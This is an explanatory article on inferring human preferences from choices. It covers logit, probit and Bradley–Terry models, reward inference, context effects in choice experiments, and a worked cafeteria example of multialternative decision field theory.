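# Learning preferences by fitting a cognitive model of human choice

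## Preferences, choices and the problem of inferring one from the other

Preference learning means inferring what a person values from what they choose. Economists use it to forecast demand, and developers of AI systems use it to train models on human judgements. Most methods give each option a fixed score and add random noise. A smaller body of work, on the border of psychology and computer science, instead fits a model of how the person deliberates, covering what they attend to, for how long, and how the options compete. Some of the model's parameters describe what the person likes and others describe how they decide, so a good fit might separate the two. The main example is multialternative decision field theory (MDFT), in which preferences build up as attention moves between the features of the options. Rahgooy, Venable and Busemeyer, in *Learning preferences in an accumulation-to-threshold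 model of decision making*, train a neural network to recover the parameters of MDFT from a person's choices.

### Options, attributes and values

The running example is a student choosing a main course in a cafeteria. The options, which together form the choice set, are salad, a burrito and vegetable pasta. The student compares them on two attributes, taste and health, and gives the salad 1 for taste and 5 for health, the burrito 5 and 1, and the pasta 2 and 3. Someone else might give the salad a 4 for taste.

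A preference is a subjective comparison of the form "this person prefers X to Y", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). A utility is a number that represents such comparisons by being higher for the preferred option. If only the ranking of three options matters, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent it as well as 300, 20 and 1. Utility in this modern sense is not a quantity of pleasure.

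On taste alone the student ranks the burrito first and the salad last, and on health the order reverses. An overall preference needs some way of trading one attribute against the other. The commonest is the weighted additive model, which multiplies each score by the importance of its attribute and adds up:

V(option) = w(taste) × taste score + w(health) × health score

With weights of 0.55 for taste and 0.45 for health, the burrito comes to 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 1 = 3.20, the salad to 2.80 and the pasta to 2.45. (Rahgooy and colleagues use the same two numbers as probabilities of attending to each attribute, which is a different idea from importance.)

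Adding up in this way makes the strong assumption that an extra point of taste is worth the same however healthy the dish is. Some psychologists reject the more basic assumption that the weights exist before anybody asks. They think people construct an overall preference when they choose, and that the wording and setting of the question influence the result, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. If they are right, some of what a learner recovers comes from the question's wording and setting.

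### Choices as noisy evidence

A student who always took the option with the highest V would eat a burrito every day. Real people vary. Economists added an explicit theory of error to their models for this reason, as Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp (2014), in *Rigorously Testing Multialternative Decision Field Theory Against Random Utility Models*, recount. The result is the random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value plus a random term, and the person takes the option with the highest total:

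U(option) = V(option) + ε(option)

ε can be read in more than one way. It can represent real wavering in the student, who thinks about health on Monday and taste on Tuesday. The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) instead treats it as the part of utility that the researcher does not know. The economist Daniel McFadden, recalling in Access Magazine how the method arose, started from variation in tastes across a population. The formula is the same in each case, even though a population of people with firm but differing tastes is very different from one person who cannot decide.

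Choices also depend on beliefs. A student who thinks the pasta is full of cream may avoid it even though how much they value health and taste hasn't changed. So a choice is evidence about preferences only when combined with assumptions about what the chooser believed. Philosophers use this point to argue against the behaviourist view that preferences are just patterns of choice.

The two main random utility models differ in the distribution of ε. The logit model uses an extreme-value distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, which leads to a simple formula:

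P(option) = exp(V of that option) ÷ sum of exp(V) over the choice set

For the burrito, exp(3.20) is 24.5. The salad contributes 16.4 and the pasta 11.6, for a total of 52.6. The probability of choosing the burrito is therefore 24.5 ÷ 52.6, or about 47 per cent.

| Option | Taste | Health | V | exp(V) | Logit probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1 | 5 | 2.80 | 16.4 | 31% |
| Burrito | 5 | 1 | 3.20 | 24.5 | 47% |
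| Vegetable pasta | 2 | 3 | 2.45 | 11.6 | 22% |

The probit model uses normally distributed errors. With three or more options it requires an integral with no closed form. With two options and independent errors of variance 1 it reduces to

P(i over j) = Φ((V(i) − V(j)) ÷ √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For burrito against salad this gives 61 per cent, and the logit formula gives 60, so the choice between them matters little here.

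The Bradley–Terry model covers comparisons of two items. Each item has a positive strength s, and

P(i over j) = s(i) ÷ (s(i) + s(j))

Setting s equal to exp(V) turns this into the two-option logit, the usual model in AI for learning from comparisons. Annotators compare two pieces of behaviour, and a program fits a "reward model", a function that scores behaviour, to their answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry likelihood as typical for this purpose.

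Choices do not fully determine the values and weights in these formulas. Only differences in value affect the choice. In a worked probit example from khakieconomics' *A simple model of choice* (2019), an option worth 3 beats an option worth 1 with probability 0.92, and adding 50 to both values does not change this. The size of the weights is also hard to interpret. Making the student's weights five times larger would raise the logit probability of the burrito from 47 to 86 per cent, but so would making the noise five times smaller. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* explains that choices fix only the product of the weights and a scale parameter that reflects the noise. A large fitted weight on taste can therefore mean that the student cares a lot about taste or that the student chooses very consistently.

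### Models of how to choose and of how people do choose

Some models of choice are normative, meaning they describe how a person ought to choose. The standard one, expected utility, ranks risky options by the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Its failure as a description of behaviour began to show in the 1950s, when the economist Maurice Allais asked people to make two choices. The first was between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second was between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of five million in the second. No expected-utility maximiser can do both, because the second pair is the first pair with an 89 per cent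 chance of a million removed from each option. In one later experiment, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), 17 of 29 subjects chose this way.

Leonard Savage, who had written the best-known axioms for expected utility, also chose this way when Allais asked him. On reflection, he decided that his choices had been a mistake and kept the axioms. Anyone who tries to learn preferences from behaviour has to decide whether Savage's initial choices or his later judgment better reflected his preferences.

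Behavioural decision models aim to describe what people do, mistakes included. The most influential is prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, attach value to gains and losses instead of to final wealth. The value curve flattens out in both directions and is steeper for losses than for gains. Decision weights replace probabilities, and they are generally lower than the probabilities except when these are small. For a bet with probability p of a gain and 1 − p of a loss, the later version of the theory, from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), comes to

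value = w⁺(p) × u(gain) + w⁻(1 − p) × λ × u(loss)

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, u(loss) is negative, and λ measures loss aversion: how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size.

Random utility models are outcome models. They predict which option a person picks but don't describe how the person reaches that choice. A cognitive process model also describes the steps. MDFT belongs to a family of process models that Berkowitsch and colleagues call sequential sampling models, in which a person gathers evidence about the options over time and chooses when the evidence for one of them passes a threshold. The distinction between outcome and process models is not entirely sharp, since Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory also includes an "editing" phase in which people simplify the options before evaluating them. But prospect theory doesn't model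 time or attention, so it doesn't predict how long the student will stand at the counter.

The extra detail could matter even to someone who cares only about preferences. In the logit model, the odds of choosing a burrito over a salad are exp(0.4), about 1.5 to 1, whatever else is on the menu. People often break this rule, and these departures, called context effects, are a main argument for process models.

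### What a refused bet reveals

Suppose a person refuses an even bet to win or lose 100 dollars. Collins points out in *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet* that what we can infer about the person depends on the decision model we assume.

In a model where value is linear in money, probabilities count at face value and losses count double, the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −50. The person refuses because of loss aversion, and an extra dollar is worth the same to them at any level of wealth. An expected-utility model has no loss-aversion parameter, so it can explain the refusal only by a curved utility function, in which winning 100 dollars would add less utility than losing 100 would take away. Even the slightest such curvature is enough for this bet, because its average gain is zero.

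The two explanations have different implications when the bet is favourable. Suppose that, at any level of wealth, a person would refuse to risk 100 dollars for an even chance of winning 110. The loss-aversion model gives this bet a score of −45, so it predicts the refusal. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows that, under expected utility, the same person must also refuse to risk 1,000 dollars for an even chance of winning any sum, however large.

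If a person refuses a bet with equal chances of losing 10 dollars and gaining 11, the dollars gained must be worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much to them as the dollars lost. Because each further dollar is worth no more than the one before, the eleventh dollar above their current wealth is worth at most 10/11 as much as the tenth dollar below it. If they would still refuse the bet when 21 dollars richer, the value of a dollar falls by at least the same factor again, and so on for each further 21 dollars. After 43 such steps, when the person is less than 900 dollars richer, a dollar is worth under 2 per cent of what it was at the start, and hardly anyone values money that way.

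So an adviser who assumed that this person maximizes expected utility would turn down, on their behalf, a 50-50 bet to lose 1,000 or win 10,000. If the adviser instead assumed that the person values money linearly but weights losses twice as heavily as gains, the bet would be worth +4,000 and the adviser would accept it.

More data can help decide between the two. In *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) offered 77 students in Rotterdam an even bet to win 11 euros or lose 10, and 88 per cent refused. They separately measured the students' utility, which was linear over such amounts, and their loss aversion, which was about 2. When they adjusted the odds to cancel each student's probability weighting, 87 per cent still refused. They then presented a bet with the same final amounts in two ways. When it involved a possible loss, 78 per cent played safe, compared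 with 62 per cent when every outcome looked like a gain. A theory in which only final wealth matters cannot explain that difference.

This is good evidence for loss aversion over small stakes, though the sample was small and mostly finance students, and other researchers still dispute loss aversion in general. Fitting a model to choices also cannot establish whether the factor of two is part of a person's preferences or an error to remove when inferring them. Many theorists regard this kind of dependence on framing as irrational, and if they are right, the factor may be an error.

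AI researchers have studied the same problem under the name "reward inference". *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated irrational choosers and compared two ways of inferring their rewards. One used the correct model of the chooser, and the other always assumed a "Boltzmann-rational" chooser, who picks better courses of action with exponentially higher probability, much as in logit. Assuming the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted chooser sees only four steps ahead, so it misses a distant reward and walks to the nearest one. An observer who assumes good foresight concludes from this that the distant reward cannot be much better.

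Mistakes about the choice set can be just as bad. If the burritos had sold out, the student's choice of salad is no evidence that they prefer salad to burritos. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the person's choice is the worst, by their true preferences, of the options the observer thinks they had, so the observer updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want.

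Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how accurate the model of human choice has to be in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that small biases, if an adversary picks them, can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Where those assumptions hold, it is worth improving models of human choice even if they never become perfect.

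### The learning problem

The task is to take a record of choices, the choice set each one came from, and an assumed model of the chooser, and find the values that make the model reproduce the record.

With the logit model and known attribute scores, the lunch example can be solved by hand. Suppose that over 100 lunches the student takes the burrito 47 times, the salad 31 times and the pasta 22 times. In logit, the logarithm of the ratio of two frequencies estimates the difference between two values:

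- burrito minus salad: ln(47/31) = 0.416
- burrito minus pasta: ln(47/22) = 0.759

The burrito has 4 more points of taste than the salad and 4 fewer of health, so 4 × w(taste) − 4 × w(health) = 0.416. It has 3 more points of taste than the pasta and 2 fewer of health, so 3 × w(taste) − 2 × w(health) = 0.759. Solving the two equations gives w(taste) = 0.55 and w(health) = 0.45, the weights that generated the probabilities.

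Real counts would be less tidy. If four of those lunches had been salads instead of burritos, the estimates would be 0.57 for taste and 0.52 for health, making taste look only slightly more important. The calculation also assumed that the six attribute scores were known. If they are not, the three frequencies, which must add up to 100, are not enough to determine all the unknowns.

Rahgooy and colleagues pose this harder version for MDFT. The data are the distributions of choices from several choice sets, along with the threshold at which deliberation stopped in each. The data don't include what the student was attending to at any point before choosing. Rahgooy and colleagues hold some of the model's parameters fixed and look for the student's evaluations of the options, the probabilities of attending to each attribute, or both, that make the model's simulated choices match the observed ones.

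## How the other options on offer change what people choose

The three best-known context effects are the similarity, attraction and compromise effects. *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend, 2001), which introduced MDFT, defines all three with the example of someone buying a car. Car A performs better, and car B is more economical to drive.

### Three effects and two rules

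Suppose that 55 per cent of buyers choose A when only A and B are on offer. A manufacturer then adds S, which is nearly a copy of A. The buyers who favoured A divide evenly between A and S, at 27.5 per cent each. B keeps its 45 per cent and is now the most popular car. This is the similarity effect: a new option takes more from the option it resembles, so that the order of the original two reverses. Writing P(A; AB) for the probability of choosing A when A and B are on offer, the effect occurs whenever

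P(A; AB) > P(B; AB) and P(B; ABS) > P(A; ABS)

The reversal violates independence from irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The weaker form of IIA requires that if people choose one option at least as often as another from some set, they also do so from any larger set that contains it. The stronger form, which the logit model satisfies, requires the ratio between the two options' shares to stay the same whatever else is on offer. Bradley–Terry strengths of 55 for A, 55 for S and 45 for B fit every pairwise comparison of these cars perfectly, so someone who collected only pairwise comparisons would not notice the violation. But with the same strengths, the logit model predicts that B will get 45/155 of the choices among all three, or 29 per cent instead of 45.

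For the attraction effect, the new car D is slightly worse than A on both attributes but still beats B on quality. D is a "decoy", A the "target" and B the "competitor". Hardly anyone buys D, but its presence makes more people buy A:

P(A; ABD) > P(A; AB)

This violates regularity, the rule that adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing one that was already there. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, whatever the distribution of its errors, as long as adding D doesn't change the values and errors of A and B. Whenever A has the highest total of the three cars, it also has a higher total than B, so A can't be chosen more often from all three than from A and B alone.

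In the compromise effect, car C lies between A and B on both attributes. Buyers split evenly between the cars in each pair, but when all three are on offer they choose C more often than either A or B. This violates IIA, under which the three cars would remain tied. It need not violate regularity, since C's share might still fall from 50 per cent in the pairs to 40 per cent in the set of three.

| Effect | Added option | Result | Rule broken | Models excluded |
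|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Near-copy of A | A falls behind B | IIA | Logit; probit with independent, equally variable errors |
| Attraction | Slightly worse version of A | A's share rises | Regularity | All random utility models |
| Compromise | Extreme option that leaves C in the middle | C leads, despite ties in pairs | IIA | Logit; probit with independent, equally variable errors |

A probit model can explain the similarity effect if the errors for A and S are positively correlated. But correlating the errors of similar options makes the compromise effect harder to explain, because a car that resembles both extremes would have errors correlated with both and would seldom be chosen. Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model explains the similarity effect but obeys regularity, and a later model by Tversky and Simonson explains the other two effects but not similarity. Roe and colleagues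 proposed MDFT, in which similar options inhibit each other, as the first model to explain all three effects.

A population's choice shares can show a similarity effect even if each person's tastes are fixed. The numbers in the example follow if 55 per cent of buyers always want quality and 45 per cent always want economy. The attraction effect can't arise this way, because a mixture of people who each obey regularity also obeys it. This makes attraction the most informative of the three effects, and researchers have argued about it the most.

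### The evidence for attraction

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices in six product classes, with each option described by two numbers. In one example, the target beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, and the competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40 was worse than the target but cheaper than the competitor. In comparisons between groups, adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average, with increases in 18 of 24 cases. Only 2 per cent of choices went to a decoy.

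Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. They switched between target and competitor 109 times, and 69 of those switches were from the target to the competitor. The target's share was 56 per cent with the decoy and 53 per cent without, a much smaller effect that was only marginally significant when Huber and colleagues counted choices of the decoy as choices against the target. They suspected that some students had repeated their earlier answers.

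*Attraction Effect in Risky Choice Can Be Explained by Subjective Distance* (Mohr, Heekeren and Rieskamp, 2017) reports a more controlled test on individuals. The researchers first found pairs of gambles that each of 18 people liked about equally, then had them choose repeatedly, with and without a third gamble. When the third gamble was a decoy, worse than one of the pair (the target) but not the other, the target's share rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. A third gamble that was worse than both didn't significantly change how often people chose the target, so the number of options doesn't explain the result.

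The effect helps some targets more than others. A meta-analysis in *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* (Heath and Chatterjee, 1995) found violations of IIA throughout, but violations of regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand. Decoys typically did not increase the share of lower-quality brands. The paper's own experiment found the same asymmetry in one population and the opposite in another.

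### Numbers, pictures and drinks

Most of these experiments described options with numbers, which is not how people usually encounter a drink or a hotel room. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies that test whether this matters. They found an attraction effect in four of five cases when numbers alone described the options, in two of five when a picture or verbal description accompanied the numbers, and in none of 27 when people could taste, touch or see at least one of the attributes.

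In one comparison, Frederick and colleagues had people choose between a 73 per cent chance of $12 and a 28 per cent chance of $33, with a 28 per cent chance of $30 as the decoy. The decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21 to 37 per cent when the probabilities were given as figures, but only from 34 to 35 per cent when they were shown as shaded areas of a wheel. The researchers also found hints of a "repulsion effect", in which a decoy makes people less likely to choose the option it resembles. The share choosing normal grape Kool-Aid over cherry fell from 53 to 39 per cent when half-strength grape was added to the choice, though the drop was just short of statistical significance.

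The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson objects in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that the effect naturally disappears when other influences on the choice are stronger, or when people are unlikely to notice that one option dominates another. This is a good reply for some of the cases, since someone who much prefers oranges will not switch to apples just because there is a mouldy apple on the table. It works less well for the gambles, where the prizes and probabilities were the same in both formats, unless people failed to see that two of the wheels had equal shaded areas.

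The largest recent test supports a middle position. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fixed their design and main analyses in advance and recruited 2,293 people online. They varied the table layout, the order of the options, and whether the options appeared as numbers or bar graphs. The attraction effect was significant in 23 of the 24 conditions, and people often chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor. The effect was weaker with bar graphs, and also when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy.

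So the effect does not require numerals. But a bar graph still shows quantities precisely, and participants did not taste or handle the products, so the result does not overturn most of Frederick and colleagues' failures to find the effect. The choice of products also mattered. Two of the six came unchanged from an earlier study that had found strong effects, and for those the effect was significant in 20 of 24 conditions. For three products with new attribute values, it was significant in 11.

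Lang (2026) reviewed research on context effects in consumer choice and found that most of it still lacks realism, mainly because the choices have no economic consequences. Lang considers the attraction and compromise effects the best supported. *Experimental evidence of context-dependent preferences in risk-free settings* found that the compromise effect persisted when participants made binding purchases in the laboratory.

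### Counting the choices correctly

Some of the disagreement comes from statistics. Many recent experiments never offer A and B alone. They offer them with a third option meant to make people choose A more often, then with a different third option meant to make people choose B more often. The target is whichever of A and B the third option is meant to favour, and the competitor is the other. The usual measure is the target's share of all choices of target or competitor, which should be 50 per cent if there is no context effect.

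Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, show that pooling choice counts across sets can produce a false context effect. Suppose a person chooses A 30 times and B 20 times from the set that should help A, and A 15 times and B 10 times from the set that should help B. The person chooses A over B by three to two in both sets, so context made no difference. But the target is A in the first set and B in the second, so pooling the counts gives the target a share of (30 + 10) ÷ 75, or 53 per cent, which looks like a small effect. Averaging the target's shares within each set, 60 and 40 per cent, gives the correct answer of 50 per cent.

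Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed five published studies with the corrected measure. They counted an effect as present when the 95 per cent interval for the average share excluded 50 per cent. The attraction effect appeared in four studies, the compromise effect in two and the similarity effect in one.

Even the corrected measure tests only IIA, because it ignores choices of the third option. The test of regularity uses the target's share of all choices. If people choose A from the pair {A, B} with probability p, regularity caps A's share at p in the first set of three and B's share at 1 − p in the second. Under regularity, the target's average share therefore cannot exceed 50 per cent, but it did in three of the four studies tested this way. The exception was a task in which people judged which rectangle was largest, which isn't a matter of preference.

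*Where are the context effects?*, Cai and Pleskac's meta-analysis of 23 papers and 29,538 observations, also found that all three effects robustly changed the relative shares of the original options, but that attraction and compromise had only weak effects on absolute shares. The evidence against IIA is therefore much stronger than the evidence against regularity. A model that replaces logit has to let an added option change the relative shares of the others, but only sometimes has to let it raise another option's absolute share.

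People differ in how the other options affect their choices, so a group average near zero can include people whose choices shift in opposite directions. In all five studies that Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed, people with a stronger attraction effect tended to have a stronger compromise effect (correlations between 0.23 and 0.55) and a weaker similarity effect.

### When people already know what they like

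Liu and Trueblood (2023), in *The effect of preference learning on context effects in multi-alternative, multi-attribute choice*, found that context effects persisted after participants had experienced some of the options, but ran in the opposite direction to the standard effects. The options were tasks of varying difficulty and length, and participants tried some of them before choosing among descriptions. The experiment tested a popular explanation of context effects, which is that people construct their preferences as they choose and compare the available options because they have no firmer basis for choosing. If so, the effects should fade once people have learned what they like.

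Liu and Trueblood conclude that people evaluate options relative to one another even when their preferences are stable. They suggest that the participants learned how much weight to give each attribute, and a model with unequal weights reproduced the choices well in simulations. This is encouraging for efforts to separate what people like from how they compare options, but the reversal is harder to explain with models built to produce the standard effects. Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022), in *Cognitive modeling of multi-attribute preferential and perceptual choices*, also found repulsion, both in a perceptual task and in a matching preference task. The multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator (MLBA), a leading rival of MDFT, could not account for it.

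### Choices that go round in a circle

Intransitive choice, in which a person prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, would be a more radical challenge to preference learning, because no assignment of fixed values can represent such preferences. Amos Tversky reported a case in 1969, using five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Some participants tended to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose chances looked nearly alike, but the better chance when comparing the two ends of the series. Tversky had selected these participants from a larger group because their early answers leaned this way, so the result is weak evidence of how common the pattern is.

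It is also easy to mistake wavering for intransitivity. Suppose the student ranks the dishes in one of three ways, each on a third of days:

- burrito, salad, pasta
- salad, pasta, burrito
- pasta, burrito, salad

The burrito then beats the salad, the salad beats the pasta, and the pasta beats the burrito, each on two days out of three. These majorities form a circle even though the student's ranking is consistent every day. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons, so if every day's ranking is consistent, the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. Only a higher total would be evidence of real intransitivity.

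Katsimpokis and colleagues report that Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalysed published results in 2011 with more suitable methods and found little evidence against transitivity. A preference learner can reasonably keep assuming that people have rankings, provided it allows those rankings to vary from one occasion to the next.

### What a preference learner has to allow for

Context effects are harder to ignore. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, 44 per cent of students chose one car over its competitor when there was no decoy, and 66 per cent did when one type of decoy favoured it. A logit model fitted to the first figure puts the car's value 0.24 below the competitor's, and one fitted to the second puts it 0.66 above. The second model would suggest that students care more about whatever that car is good at, when the main difference was a third car that hardly anyone wanted. (Fewer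 than 40 students saw that decoy, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.)

To avoid this error, a model must let the other options affect a choice without changing the person's tastes. It also needs a record of every option on offer, including those nobody picked, which a list of purchases omits. Pooled choices can show a similarity effect even when each person's tastes are fixed, so the model should be fitted to each person separately or allow tastes to differ between people.

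The strength of the context effect should also be estimated from the data. A model that always predicted attraction would be about as wrong about the people in Liu and Trueblood's experiments as logit is about Huber and colleagues' students. Hasan and colleagues note that current models, including MDFT, start from attribute values and make no predictions about how the display of the options changes the choice process. So parameters fitted to choices from a table of apartment ratings may not predict the choices of someone walking through the apartments.

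Cai and Pleskac note that nearly all studies have used one particular arrangement of options, and that MDFT and MLBA make very different predictions for other arrangements. Data from the usual arrangement alone may therefore fit both models without showing which one describes how the person compares options.

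## Decision field theory: how a preference forms during deliberation

In MDFT, a person choosing between options thinks about one attribute at a time. At each moment, their preference for each option rises or falls depending on how that option compares with the others on that attribute. These changes add up until time runs out or one option is far enough ahead, and the person chooses the leading option. Roe and colleagues developed MDFT by extending an earlier theory of two-option choices.

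### Valences

The evaluation matrix M contains the person's score for each option on each attribute. For the student in the cafeteria, M has one row per dish and two columns, one for taste and one for health.

At each step of deliberation, the student attends to only one attribute. The column vector W(t) records which one, with (1, 0) for taste and (0, 1) for health. The attention weights w are the probabilities of attending to each attribute, 0.55 for taste and 0.45 for health. In the simplest version, each step is an independent draw, so the attribute the student attends to at one step doesn't affect the next. The influence of taste also depends on its scores in M. Doubling them would make taste count for more even if the student thought about it no more often.

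The contrast matrix C compares the options. With three options it has 1 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else, so it subtracts from each option's score the average score of the other two. The result is the valence, the option's momentary advantage or disadvantage:

V(t) = C × M × W(t) + ε(t)

The last term is random noise with a mean of zero. Roe and colleagues interpret it as the effect of the minor attributes the model leaves out.

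When the student thinks about taste, the salad's valence is 1 − (5 + 2)/2 = −2.5. Leaving out the noise, the full set is:

| Dish | Taste score | Health score | Valence when attending to taste | Valence when attending to health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1 | 5 | −2.5 | 3 |
| Burrito | 5 | 1 | 3.5 | −3 |
| Vegetable pasta | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

(Rahgooy and colleagues print −3, 1 and −2 for taste because they mistakenly halve the whole difference instead of only the sum of the other two scores.) The valences in each column add up to zero, so the dishes can't all gain at once.

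### Memory and inhibition

The preferences at each step combine the previous preferences with the new valences:

P(t + 1) = S × P(t) + V(t + 1)

P(0) is normally zero for every option, but a habit or a bias towards the status quo could give one option a higher starting value.

The feedback matrix S does two jobs. Its diagonal entries set how much of an option's own preference survives to the next step. Its other entries are negative or zero, and make the options inhibit each other, more strongly the more similar they are. Rahgooy and colleagues calculate S as

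S = I − φ2 × exp(−φ1 × D²)

where I is the identity matrix, D holds the distances between options, and the squaring and exponential apply to each entry separately. An option is at distance zero from itself, so the diagonal entries are 1 − φ2. With a decay φ2 of 0.1, each preference keeps 90 per cent of its strength from one step to the next. The sensitivity φ1 controls how fast inhibition fades as options become less alike. (The paper uses the names "decay" and "sensitivity" the other way round.) In this formula φ2 is also the upper limit on inhibition, so options can't inhibit each other strongly unless preferences also fade quickly.

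For two dishes that differ by x points on taste and y points on health, the distance works out as

D = ½(x − y)² + (b/2)(x + y)²

The first term is large when one dish is better on taste and the other on health, and the second is large when one dish is better overall. The constant b, which is 10 in the example, gives extra weight to the second term. The distance between two dishes is therefore 20 if one is a point worse than the other on both attributes, but 2 if it is a point better on one and a point worse on the other.

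The salad and the burrito are 32 apart, the burrito and the pasta 17.5, and the salad and the pasta 9.5. With φ1 = 0.01, this gives

| | Salad | Burrito | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Salad** | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| **Burrito** | 0.00 | 0.90 | −0.005 |
| **Pasta** | −0.04 | −0.005 | 0.90 |

So the only sizable inhibition is between the salad and the pasta. Since S depends on the scores in M, those scores affect the choice through both the valences and the distances. MDFT therefore does not completely separate what the student likes from how the student decides.

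### Taste first or health first

Suppose the student thinks about taste and then about health. After the first step the preferences equal the taste valences: −2.5 for the salad, 3.5 for the burrito and −1 for the pasta. At the second step the salad keeps 0.9 × −2.5 = −2.25, gains 0.04 from the pasta (a negative preference times a negative entry in S), and gains 3 from the health valence. It ends at 0.79. The same calculation for the other dishes, and for the reverse order, gives:

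| Order of attention | Salad | Burrito | Pasta | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste, then health | 0.79 | 0.15 | −0.81 | Salad |
| Health, then taste | 0.20 | 0.80 | −1.11 | Burrito |

The student has the same tastes in both rows and spends the same time on each attribute, but the order matters because of decay. Each dish's two valences add up to 0.5, so with perfect memory and no inhibition the dishes would tie. Decay shrinks the first valence by a tenth and leaves the second intact, which favours whichever dish is better on the attribute the student thought about last.

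The pasta trails either way because it has no advantage on taste or health. Without noise it would never be chosen, whereas the logit model with the same scores and weights gave it 22 per cent of lunches.

### When deliberation stops

MDFT has two stopping rules. Under the fixed-time rule, something outside the person ends the deliberation, such as a car dealer who demands an answer, and the person takes whichever option they prefer most at that moment. Under the threshold rule, the person deliberates until their preference for one option reaches a set level, and takes that option. The threshold rule also predicts response times, since the number of steps depends on how the preferences change during deliberation.

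If the student has to choose after exactly two steps, they pick the burrito if the last attribute they considered was taste and the salad if it was health. If they stop at a threshold of 2.5, the first attribute determines the choice, because one step on either attribute takes a dish past the threshold. Yet both rules predict the burrito on 55 per cent of days and the salad on 45, so choices from this menu alone would not show which rule the student follows.

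Roe and colleagues also add a lower boundary, at which the person drops an option from consideration. They simulated people choosing among 2, 7 or 12 options with 12 attributes each, and put the lower boundary closer to zero for larger sets. With 12 options, the simulated people discarded about eight after considering only two attributes. With two options, they rarely discarded one early. The share of the available information they used fell from 89 per cent with two options to 25 per cent with 12. Real people also search less thoroughly when there are more options, but because the modellers moved the boundary by hand, the simulation shows only that MDFT can reproduce this pattern.

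### Where the context effects come from

The similarity effect comes from switching attention. When a car buyer thinks about quality, car A and its near-copy S both gain. When the buyer thinks about economy, only B gains. A and S therefore tend to be ahead at the same moments and split the choices made then, while B doesn't have to split the choices made when it is ahead. Inhibition isn't needed and weakens the effect.

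The attraction effect does need inhibition. A decoy that is slightly worse than A has a negative valence on average, so its preference falls below zero. Inhibition multiplies that negative preference by a negative number, which raises the preference for A. Car B gets little of this increase because it is too different from the decoy. In one of Roe and colleagues' calculations, the decoy raises A's share from 50 to 69 per cent, but it has no effect when they set the inhibition to zero.

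The pasta gives the salad a similar boost in the cafeteria. Over a long deliberation, the average preferences settle at

(I − S)⁻¹ × average valence

The salad's average valence is 0.55 × −2.5 + 0.45 × 3 = −0.025, so without inhibition its preference would settle at −0.25. With inhibition it settles at about 2.5, because the pasta, which it resembles, has fallen to −6.8. The burrito rises only from 5.75 to about 6.1. Someone who ignored the pasta's influence would overestimate how much the student likes salad.

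The same parameters can produce either the similarity effect or the attraction effect, depending on how good the third car is. Roe and colleagues start with a third car that is slightly better than A on quality and slightly worse on economy, then reduce its economy score. A has an economy score of 1 and a 55 per cent share when only A and B are on offer.

| Economy score of third car | Share of A | Share of B | Share of third car |
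|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| 0.65 | 57% | 40% | 3% |
| 0.55 | 61% | 38% | 1% |

In the first row, B has overtaken A, which is the similarity effect. In the last two rows, A's share is higher than it was without the third car, which is the attraction effect. Huber and Puto found this pattern in experiments in 1983.

MDFT also predicts which decoys help A most. A decoy that matches A on quality but is worse on economy is further from B than one that matches A on economy but is worse on quality. Some of the boost from the decoy nearer to B goes to B, so that decoy should help A less. Huber and colleagues' experiments had already found this difference.

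The compromise effect is the least intuitive. Inhibition produces it by changing which cars are ahead at the same time. It can't raise the middle car C's average preference, because A, B and C all have an average valence of zero. C is close enough to both extremes to inhibit them, but the extremes are too far apart to inhibit each other much. When preference for C is high, it pushes down preference for both A and B, and when it is low, both rise and split the choices between them. In a simulation with the threshold rule, C gets 48 per cent of choices and the extremes get 27 and 25.

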